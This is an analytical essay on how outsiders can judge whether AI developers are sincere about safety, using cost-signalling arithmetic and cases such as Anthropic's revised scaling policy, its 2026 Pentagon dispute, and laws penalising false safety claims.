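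Their stronger argument is that a rigid promise about a technology nobody yet understands can harm safety. Anthropic's older policy implied that it would need defenses against theft by the best-resourced governments once its models reached a certain level. The employee who led the rewrite saw no realistic way to build these in time without halting development, perhaps for years, while less careful rivals carried on. The prospect of a halt also put pressure on the people assessing the models. Staff have a strong reason to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if the opposite finding would cost the company billions. The employee didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure.

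He also thought the policy had worked even though the company could break it. In his view, it was the reason the company put so much effort into stopping people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because no team wanted to be responsible for missing a goal the company had announced. He is an insider with an interest in the answer, but his account is plausible, and it suggests that a revisable goal can still change what a company does.

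Critics answer that people took the policy as a promise, and that Anthropic encouraged them to. The company used the word "commitment", and the employee who led the rewrite accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Some critics go further and argue that a voluntary safeguard lasts only until it would force an expensive decision. They say outside reviews and risk reports inform the public but never compel a company to stop.

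Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The revision is only modest evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a sincere developer that thought a lone pause was useless would have made the same change. If 60% of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones would have made it, an outsider who had put the probability that Anthropic is sincere at 0.4 should lower it to 0.31. The revision is much stronger evidence about how reliable the old promise was. Anyone who had trusted Anthropic more because it promised to pause alone should withdraw that extra trust.

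If a developer has the right to revise a promise, whether it keeps the promise depends on the cheaper of two options: breaking it secretly or rewriting it openly. Suppose a secret breach has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, but an open revision costs only $500 million in lost goodwill. The developer will then keep the promise only if it would gain less than $500 million by abandoning it, however much more a secret breach would cost.

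Punishing an open revision as severely as a breach would encourage developers to hide breaches. If either would cost a developer $5 billion once outsiders knew about it, and outsiders had a 30% chance of noticing a secret breach, then a secret breach would cost $1.5 billion on average and an open revision would cost the full $5 billion. The penalty for an open revision should therefore be a little under $1.5 billion. To make the promise stronger, outsiders would have to improve their chance of detecting a breach or increase the penalty for hiding one.

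Developers could avoid much of this dispute by labeling their statements. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, wants them to explain their plans for various situations but distinguish these from binding commitments. If a commitment depends on what rivals do, the site wants the company to explain how it could be assured that they will do the same. Outsiders could then ask, for each sentence in a framework, whether the company may change it, who must approve the change, and how much notice the public would get.

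## Subtracting what a safety reputation earns

A developer can lose a valuable reputation for safety by breaking a promise, but the measures that built the reputation may already have earned back what they cost. The *gross cost* of a safety measure is what the developer spends or forgoes to carry it out, such as salaries or lost sales. The *net cost* is the gross cost minus the gains the measure would bring to any developer, sincere or not. An insincere developer will copy a measure with a very high gross cost if the net cost is low enough.

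In the earlier example, each week of delay cost an insincere developer $150 million and a sincere one $50 million, and convincing outsiders was worth $600 million to either. Suppose that announcing a delay also brings any developer $300 million in publicity, perhaps because customers assume that a model in need of extra tests must be powerful. The developer gets this gain whatever outsiders conclude about its motives. With amounts in millions of dollars, the conditions become:

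Insincere developer loses by imitating: 150t > 600 + 300, so t > 6

Sincere developer at least breaks even: 50t ≤ 600 + 300, so t ≤ 18

A five-week delay no longer separates the two types. It still costs an insincere developer $750 million gross, but only $450 million net, which is less than the $600 million reward. Outsiders who overlooked the publicity would wrongly take the delay as proof of sincerity.

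| Effect of publicity on any developer that delays | Delay must be longer than | Sincere developer will wait up to |
|---|---|---|
| Loses $300 million | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| None | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Gains $300 million | 6 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Gains $600 million | 8 weeks | 24 weeks |

Bad publicity makes a short delay better evidence of sincerity, because an insincere developer has less reason to copy it. Bad publicity also discourages sincere developers from waiting long.

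Even when a delay earns good publicity, sincere developers can distinguish themselves if they can wait long enough. But suppose no developer can wait more than six weeks, because a rival's next release would then make its model obsolete. If the publicity were worth $1 billion, a six-week delay would cost an insincere developer only $900 million. The publicity alone would be enough to make every developer announce a delay, so outsiders would still put the probability that a given developer is sincere at 0.4.

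This subtraction leaves out gains that only a sincere developer can get. If the $300 million came from engineers who could see how the company really worked and would stay only if it was sincere, any delay longer than 4 weeks and no longer than 18 would distinguish sincere developers from insincere ones.

### Recruits

Staff have imposed the most visible penalties for broken safety promises, so they may also offer the largest rewards for good conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice X. When these candidates accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in X after hearing this from a few people.

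Amodei has seen this firsthand, but he has an interest in the conclusion and doesn't name the practices or the companies. The recruit's message is also cheap talk, and the new employer asked for it. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates mention X because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, which would mislead rivals about how much X matters. Candidates do prepare carefully for these interviews. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic asks them a blunt question about money, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews.

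Where engineers go is better evidence than the reasons they give. *#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of staff turnover, found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one.

None of this isolates the effect of safety. Anthropic was growing fast, and a growing company naturally hires more people from its rivals than it loses to them. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's commitment to safety as one apparent attraction, citing Jan Leike's move from OpenAI, but also reported that Anthropic's latest models had beaten OpenAI's and Google's at software engineering. DeepMind kept almost as many of its recruits as Anthropic did, without making safety as central to its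 image.

Amodei also said that many of his employees had refused $100 million offers from Meta, as Fortune (2025) reported that August. Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion. By October 2026 it was planning to sell shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, about 16 times as much. Ignoring any dilution from new shares, an employee who held $10 million of stock in 2025 would have had about $160 million at that valuation. Nobody could be sure of that in 2025, but someone who expected rapid growth could have turned Meta down for financial reasons.

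The pay that recruits knowingly give up would be a better measure. If 200 researchers each joined a developer for $500,000 a year less than its rivals had offered, with similar work and prospects for their shares, its reputation would be worth $100 million a year in salaries alone. No developer seems to have published the figures needed to calculate this.

### Business customers

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei attributed Anthropic's commercial success to its goal of building safe AI, arguing that businesses want models they can easily control and understand.

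This claim comes from a seller and covers only part of what people mean by safety. A bank benefits directly from buying a model that follows instructions, so any developer would want to supply one. Safeguards against biological weapons, however, mostly protect people who aren't paying for them.

Customers are also better at judging everyday faults than precautions against disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that public tests measure how often models make things up and that reviewers report on the code models write. It also describes how a shared industry reputation lets less careful companies benefit from their competitors' higher standards. A developer that pays for better precautions may therefore gain only part of the resulting goodwill.

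Some precautions lose business. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 but quietly reduced its performance for customers using it to build their own AI software or hardware, officially to stop foreign adversaries and rival laboratories from improving their technology. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, developers suspected Anthropic of keeping its best technology for its own products, and after a public backlash the company agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. If customers attribute a restriction to greed, it earns the developer no reputation for safety, even if its purpose was sincere.

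Promises to slow down can unsettle customers too. In September 2026, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the two companies' pledges had worried some startups that buy their models. Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Gets a Push From Anthropic and OpenAI* explains that these customers often plan products around models that don't exist yet. A slower release schedule can therefore disrupt what they have promised their own customers. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the slowdown would apply to the largest training runs, not to products already on sale. It isn't known whether any of the worried startups switched to another developer.

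Anthropic's sales also suggest that customers care a lot about how capable a model is. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of one quarter's revenue. Some of this revenue may have come from customers switching from older Claude models, but the figure still suggests that holding back a new model is expensive. Quarterly revenue growth then fell from 145% to 45%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the drop mainly to weaker models relative to competitors. Anthropic's safety reputation did not prevent the slowdown, though it may have made it milder.

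### Consumers

Most American adults tell pollsters that AI companies are doing too little to prevent harm, but a worried person may still buy the cheaper or more capable product. The closest measurements of what consumers would pay for safety come from studies of privacy.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* describes an experiment in which people chose between subscription plans with randomly assigned prices and privacy features. The random assignment let the researchers estimate how much each feature and each extra dollar changed people's choices. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of a dollar gives the feature's value in dollars. For example, if human review lowered a plan's attractiveness by 1.12 points and each extra dollar a month lowered it by 0.1 points, avoiding human review would be worth $11.20 a month.

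*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reported values for keeping people at the company from reading one's conversations, avoiding sponsored answers, and keeping one's data out of training. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping data out of training was worth $2.97. Respondents gave price as their main reason for 38% of their choices.

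*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports another experiment, which offered people a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Users of the experiment's personalized AI service bid more for the label, on average, than economic theory predicted. The paper cautions that many real labels could not send such a strong signal because they do not remove all uncertainty.

Both experiments suggest that consumers will pay for protection when they understand it and believe in it. They will probably pay less for protection against a catastrophe, because someone who pays to make a global disaster slightly less likely shares the benefit with everyone, including people who bought the cheaper product, whereas someone who pays for privacy keeps all the benefit. No comparable experiment seems to have measured how much consumers value a developer's reputation for preventing catastrophes.

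### Investors and regulators

Stock prices are an imperfect measure of how investors react to a safety position. On the first trading day after Amodei published his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, shares in AI-related companies fell. Under30CEO reported that SoftBank, which owned 13% of OpenAI, closed 10.7% below the previous week's price, and that the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell 6.3%.

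If the essay caused the whole fall in SoftBank's shares, and investors thought a slowdown would halve the company's value, they must have raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by about 21 percentage points. That would be a large response to an essay that committed nobody to anything. But other news may have contributed, and the fall reflects the expected cost of slowing down the whole industry. We can't infer from it whether investors would pay more for a developer they considered safe, and Anthropic's own shares were not yet on the market.

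The company's prospectus, published the following month, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak. Mowshowitz thought the document played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. If investors had been eager to pay for such sacrifices, Anthropic would have had good reason to advertise them. But prospectuses are cautious documents, so this is only weak evidence about what investors want.

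Goodwill from regulators is even harder to value, because much of it would consist of rules they decided not to write. It can also be negative. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's work on AI risks and regulation has led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Supporters of regulation can be dissatisfied too. An AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked in October 2026 and met a backlash. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the company's response still didn't address the heart of the matter.

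Political retaliation can also affect how other audiences, such as customers, treat a developer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. These are possible losses, and companies about to sell shares have reason to list every loss they can think of.

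So the publicity term in the delay example could be positive or negative, possibly depending on who is in power. An assessor who can't put a number on it should at least test whether the conclusion holds for both a plausible gain and a plausible loss.

### Funds that signed a pledge

The investment industry has better data on whether people reward a promise without checking it. Signatories to the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006, commit to considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2023) examines what happened after actively managed American mutual funds signed.

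Funds attracted more money after signing. An early version of the study put the increase at 4.3% a quarter over the following six quarters, according to ThinkAdvisor (2020). If that compounded, a fund with $1 billion would have attracted about $290 million. At an invented but plausible annual fee of 0.7%, the extra money would bring in about $2 million a year. Signing would have to cost more than that to deter a fund that had no intention of changing.

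Kim and Yoon found that the average ESG score of the funds' holdings stayed about the same. They also found no meaningful change in how the funds screened companies, engaged with them or voted as shareholders. Institutional Investor's *Signing the UN PRI Brings In More Money and Lowers Returns* reported that signatories were 30% more likely to stay silent on environmental issues when shareholders voted.

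Kim and Yoon also found that signatories had been no better than other funds on ESG issues before they joined, so a client learned little from the signature about whether a fund had been managing its money responsibly. Many funds still advertised the signature on their websites and in their marketing. Kim and Yoon say a reasonable reader could see this as greenwashing, or making a business look more responsible than it is, though they add that they measured only results and may have missed genuine efforts. Funds also chose whether to sign, so some of the extra money may have come from marketing or other changes made at the same time.

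After joining, signatories have to file detailed annual reports on their practices. Ceccarelli, Glossner and Homanen (2023), in *Catering through transparency*, found that voluntary disclosure of this kind helps clients direct responsible investment to the institutions that do more to apply ESG principles. The two findings are compatible because detailed reports differ between funds and let clients compare them, while a signature is the same for every fund.

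AI developers differ from these funds in two ways. First, clients of responsible funds partly want responsible investing, while most customers of AI companies want a capable model, so the reward for signing a safety pledge is probably smaller. Second, outsiders know much less about what happens inside an AI company than about funds, which disclose what they own and how they vote. Even with that disclosure, clients rewarded funds for a signature that had little connection with their holdings or votes, so any reward for a safety pledge is even less likely to depend on whether the AI company keeps it.

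### Two readings of the "race to the top"

Amodei calls his strategy for improving the whole industry a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, employees or customers reward the company for it, and competitors copy it to win the same rewards. He believes this can counteract commercial pressure to cut corners.

A less hopeful reading is that outsiders reward whatever looks like a responsible practice. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in goodwill by giving outside evaluators access to its work. Real access costs $60 million a year, mostly in staff time and risk to trade secrets, and token access costs $5 million. A developer interested only in profit would choose token access, which nets $95 million instead of $40 million. If outsiders discovered token access with probability q and then withheld the whole reward, it would net 100(1 − q) − 5 million dollars on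 average, so real access would be more profitable only if q were above 55%. The race leads to real improvements when the people giving the rewards can usually distinguish real practices from token ones.

Developers' safety frameworks fit either reading. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy and that the other companies all followed within a few months. Some close competitors may have, but most of the industry's frameworks came out only in the year of the Seoul deadline. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could explain the similarity between frameworks just as well. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low scores, which also suggests that companies copied the form more readily than the strictest contents.

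A more recent test of Amodei's theory is the promise to embed evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic made it first and OpenAI soon followed, as the theory predicts. But Mowshowitz wrote two months later that the companies were giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Even partial access may be a real improvement on none. Whether competition leads to full access probably depends on whether recruits and customers ask what the evaluators can see.

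Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading has the side effect of accelerating the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks encouraging others to race toward them while also racing to build more powerful AI is a poor bargain. Rivals under pressure may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a pre-registered study in which falling behind led players to develop a technology less safely. If real companies behave like these players, a leader could improve its rivals' published policies while making their actual development less safe.

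### Profitable acts and sincere motives

Profiting from safety measures doesn't show that a developer is insincere, though critics sometimes conclude that it does. If a delay is profitable for every developer, sincere or not, it shouldn't change an outsider's belief in a developer's sincerity. That belief should fall only if insincere developers were more likely to delay than sincere ones.

A sincere developer that wants its rivals to adopt a safety practice has a reason to look for a profitable one, because insincere rivals won't copy it otherwise. So the measures that spread best through a race to the top are often the ones that reveal least about the sincerity of the developer that started it. If every developer ends up with good safeguards, outsiders will be safer but still won't know which companies are sincere.

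The same subtraction applies to the nine decisions that Amodei listed in October 2026 as costly to Anthropic but good for safety. He said the company had its first Mythos-class models in February and limited them to a small group of cyber-defense partners until June, probably sacrificing much of a several-month lead. The lost lead is a gross cost. An assessor should subtract any gain from the attention given to a model too dangerous to release, but nobody has measured that gain. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion by June, according to The Decoder, but it might have grown faster if Mythos had been on sale.

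Amodei's list also included turning away firms under Chinese control. Constantin reports this as a commercial sacrifice, and it surely lost the company some sales, but it may also have won goodwill in Washington. The strict biological safeguards seem harder to explain by what they earn, at least from customers, because they annoy legitimate users and give competitors a sales argument. If Amodei's account of the lost business is accurate, the safeguards' net cost may be close to their gross cost. They would then be better evidence of sincerity than a more famous decision that had the same gross cost but brought good publicity.

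## Weighing cost against gain in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for two purposes. The government stopped buying from the company and tried to keep military contractors from using Claude, while others praised the refusal. What the refusal shows about Anthropic's motives depends on the net cost the company expected at the time.

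### The refusal and the government's response

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). By then it had been supplying the military for a year, and it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.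 He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. He said neither use had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts.

The next day Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In a post reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), he accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, TechInformed reported. President Trump told all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, according to Firstpost's *'Unprecedented': Anthropic responds to Hegseth's directive calling company a 'supply chain risk'*. The formal designation followed in early March.

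The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough, without proof of malice, that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates that changed its behavior. The law firm points out that the government needed to win only once, because contractors that use Claude on federal work face legal risk under either designation.

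On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

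### What Anthropic lost and gained

Most of the cost figures come from statements Anthropic's executives filed in court in March, which The Standard lists in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The best-known sign of a gain is the Claude app's popularity, which LightSource describes.

| Cost or gain | Size | Could Anthropic have expected it on February 26? |
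|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Loss of more than $150 million a year | Yes, because the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude |
| Public-sector business as a whole | Up to all of the more than $500 million a year expected in 2026 | Partly, since Trump's order went beyond the Pentagon's threats |
| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | Loss of more than $100 million in anticipated revenue | Partly, for the same reason |
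| Banks and other financial companies | Talks worth about $180 million disrupted, and one $10 million contract halved | Partly, because the Pentagon had threatened the designation |
| Legal expense | No public figure | Yes, if the Pentagon carried out its threats |
| Political hostility | No reliable price | Yes, though not how long it would last |
| Consumer interest | First place among free apps in Apple's US store on February 28 | Some increase, but probably not first place |
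| New subscriptions and job applicants | No public figure | Some increase |

The losses overlap, so adding them up would count some twice. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He was trying to persuade a court to stop those actions, which gave him a reason to stress the harm.

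A few days earlier, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected, though he had a reason to play down its effect. He and Rao could both have been right, because Amodei was describing the designation's legal reach, while Rao allowed for customers who would read the ban as broadly as possible. More than 100 business customers had already contacted the company in alarm.

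Anthropic grew so fast afterwards that its total revenue can't show how much the dispute cost it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and Mowshowitz puts the third quarter at $16.8 billion. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $3 billion over those nine months, it would have lost about 8% of its potential revenue and still reported very rapid growth. Rao had also feared that raising money would become more expensive. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, a record for a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether investors demanded better terms because of the dispute.

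The goodwill was real, but nobody has convincingly estimated its monetary value. A top app ranking reflects downloads, and people who download a free app may never pay for it. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). Investors who spoke to Fortune (2026) in March were fairly relaxed. One said the Pentagon deal was "really just one contract", and another, Patrick Hable, expected the affair to be a net benefit: "Contracts lost but millions of supporters won."

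The hostility has outlasted the news coverage that boosted the app. In June Hegseth boasted that he had expelled Anthropic "forever", and his department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic was then also fighting a government export control on its models, which the government might have imposed even without the dispute. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon in court in November. The think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI, so statements that had cost almost nothing to publish were now helping the company's opponents.

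### What Anthropic could expect when it refused

Amodei's statement of February 26 shows that he knew the refusal could be expensive. He wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and force the company to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

He also had reasons to doubt that the government would go that far. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. No American company had ever received the designation. The military relied on Claude and used it in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic could reasonably hope for a compromise.

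How much the refusal reveals about Anthropic's sincerity depends on the losses and gains it expected. Outsiders can only guess at these, even knowing that the designation followed. Suppose Anthropic saw an 80% chance of losing $500 million in government business and a 30% chance that a designation would cost it another $2 billion. Its expected loss was then $1 billion. If it also expected goodwill worth $300 million, it expected to lose $700 million overall, and few insincere companies would have copied the refusal. But if Anthropic put the chance of a designation at 5% and the goodwill at $600 million, it expected to come out $100 million ahead.

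A developer that defies the Pentagon now knows that the government will use the designation and that an appeals court has upheld it. If it expects no more goodwill than Anthropic did, its refusal would be stronger evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's was.

Anthropic also had to decide whether to keep refusing after the threats had been carried out. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it vowed that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. By then the company had a much better idea of what refusing would cost, which makes its persistence more informative. But the public vow meant that giving in would have been costly too. If, for example, holding out cost $2 billion and a public retreat would have cost $1.5 billion in lost trust among staff and customers, the net cost of holding out was only $500 million.

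### What its rivals accepted

The Pentagon had told Anthropic that it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's post. It said the agreement also guarded against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Altman said he hoped to calm the dispute. Amodei responded by calling OpenAI's staff "gullible" in an internal memo, according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026). When the memo leaked, he apologized for its tone and noted that OpenAI itself had come to describe its announcement of the deal as confusing.

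If the Pentagon kept to its condition, OpenAI gave up the right to refuse a lawful use merely because it thought the use harmful, and so did Google and xAI in any deal on the same terms. A contract that accepts any lawful use can still mention surveillance or weapons, but those clauses may prohibit only what the law already prohibits. Buying location records in bulk, Amodei's example, is legal. To compare the companies, an assessor would need to know who decides if a use breaks the contract, and whether the developer can switch off the model if the two sides disagree.

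A rival that accepted the condition could still have been sincere about safety. It may have believed that an elected government should make these decisions, or that refusing would only hand the work to a less careful supplier. It may also have just wanted the contract. Signing was consistent with all of these motives, and Anthropic's removal made the contract more valuable to all its competitors.

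### Principle, brand or control

Anthropic's supporters believe it accepted losses for the sake of its principles. If they are right, it should have held the same position before the dispute drew public attention, and should keep it after the publicity fades, even if the losses continue. The record fits so far. Anthropic was still in court nine months later, and according to Amodei its earlier contracts had never covered the two uses. He also said in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese-linked firms. Cutting off those firms could have won favor in Washington, whereas its stand against the Pentagon lost favor there, so a wish to please the government can't explain both decisions.

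However, the principle is narrower than some admirers suppose. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because they don't yet work well enough, and he offered to help improve them. An insincere company might also refuse to supply an unreliable part for a weapon, because it would share the blame if the weapon killed the wrong people.

Hegseth called the refusal "virtue-signaling", in effect an investment in Anthropic's brand. A company with that motive would choose limits that most voters like, publicize the dispute, and seek a settlement once the losses exceeded the goodwill. The two limits were popular, and the app did well. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and those were the customers the dispute alarmed. The company also offered the military its models at nominal cost during the transition, and Amodei said that escalation was not in its interest. The brand explanation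 is most plausible if Anthropic underestimated the punishment. By punishing Anthropic so severely, Hegseth made the same stance a much worse investment for anyone who might copy it.

The Pentagon describes the dispute as one about control. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, far more than the two exceptions Anthropic acknowledges. If the dispute was about control, the two sides should have fought even over uses the military had no immediate plans for, and the government should have objected to any supplier with a veto. Neither side gave way, even though Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected a single mission. The appeals court's concern that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery is also consistent with a dispute about control. Amodei insisted that military decisions belong to the military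 and that he wanted only to exclude two broad kinds of use. But even a company that cared little about surveillance might refuse to let a customer rewrite its terms of service through threats.

These explanations can all be partly true, and some of their predictions overlap. A settlement would help distinguish them. If Anthropic accepted "any lawful use" in exchange for an end to the designation, the explanation that it acted on principle would be less convincing. If the Pentagon promised in writing never to use Claude for either purpose but still refused to let Anthropic enforce the promise, control would look like the main issue.

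### From two uses of AI to catastrophic risk

The refusal is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept losses over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence that it would slow its research to avoid a catastrophe. Two days before Amodei's statement, the company had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

The two decisions are consistent. Anthropic lost customers by refusing but could still train its next model, whereas it could lose its place among the leading developers by pausing. Its annual sales to the Pentagon, $150 million, were equivalent to about 3% of its 2025 revenue. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which is the kind of work a slowdown would restrict.

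Suppose an outsider sees a 40% chance that a developer would accept large losses over the two military uses, and also a 40% chance that it would slow down alone because of catastrophic risk. If 80% of developers willing to accept those losses would refuse the Pentagon, compared with 20% of the others, a refusal raises the first estimate to 73%. The refusal is weaker evidence about slowing down, because many developers that dislike surveillance would never slow down alone, and some that would slow down are willing to arm the military. If 50% of developers willing to slow down would refuse the Pentagon, compared with 40% of those unwilling, the same refusal raises the second estimate only to 45%.

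The second estimate rises at all partly because Anthropic's leaders have now shown that they can hold a position for months while a powerful customer punishes the company for it. A developer that slowed down alone would also have to withstand pressure, from investors and perhaps from a government that wanted to stay ahead of China.

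## Checking for legal penalties and outside verification

Outsiders can only guess what Anthropic expected to lose when it refused the Pentagon. Judging a developer's statements takes less guesswork when a law punishes false ones or an independent party can check them.

### How a penalty makes words informative

If a developer wants as much trust as possible no matter how dangerous its model is, people can learn nothing about the danger from its statements alone. Kartik found that when lying carries a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, people can learn something even from a speaker with this motive.

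Suppose a model's true safety is a score from 0 to 100, and each point of trust is worth $10 million to the developer. If the developer overstates the score, its expected penalty is $1 million times the square of the exaggeration, which is $1 million for one point and $25 million for five. A developer whose model scores 60 will claim 65. Claiming 66 would gain it another $10 million in trust but add $11 million to its expected penalty, while claiming 64 would lose it $10 million in trust and save only $9 million.

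Outsiders who know these figures subtract 5 from the claim to get the true score. Every developer exaggerates, though those near the bottom of the scale exaggerate less, and outsiders aren't misled. No single developer benefits from being honest, because outsiders would take a truthful claim of 60 to mean 55. Doubling the penalty would halve the exaggeration to 2.5 points.

The method fails near the top of the scale because no developer can claim more than 100. In this example, every developer whose model scores above about 92 claims 100. Outsiders also need to know how much each developer gains from trust. A developer that gained $20 million per point would exaggerate by 10 points, so a claim of 65 could come from a model that scores 60 or one that scores 55.

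### Laws that punish false safety claims

Several laws impose a cost of this kind on AI developers. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, including testing and incident reporting for the most powerful ones. The other laws in the table are older and apply to companies of every kind. A fact is *material* if it would matter to a reasonable investor's or consumer's decision.

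| Law | What the developer must have done | Who can act | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities Act, section 11 | Sold shares on a filing that misstated a material fact or left out a required one | Investors who bought the shares | Their losses, up to the total offering price |
| US securities fraud rule (10b-5) | Misled investors about a material fact, knowingly or recklessly | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and criminal prosecutors | Investors' losses, fines, and prison for individuals |
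| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, section 5 | Made a material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | The FTC | Usually an order at first, then over $50,000 for each violation of the order |
| California's SB 53 | Made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or failed to follow its own framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Acted unlawfully or unfairly, or was likely to deceive the public | State and local prosecutors, and people who lost money | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
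| EU AI Act | Broke its duties, or gave regulators misleading information | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that has just sold shares could lose far more under securities law than under SB 53 or the EU's rules. If a false statement in Anthropic's prospectus came to light and caused the shares it sold for $81.3 billion in November 2026 to fall 10% below the offering price, investors could claim about $8 billion. The maximum penalty under SB 53 for a single false statement is $1 million, which would hardly deter a developer that stood to gain $2 billion by skipping promised tests. The EU's limit on fines depends on the previous year's revenue, so it is low relative to the current revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, which would have limited a fine in 2026 to $138 million.

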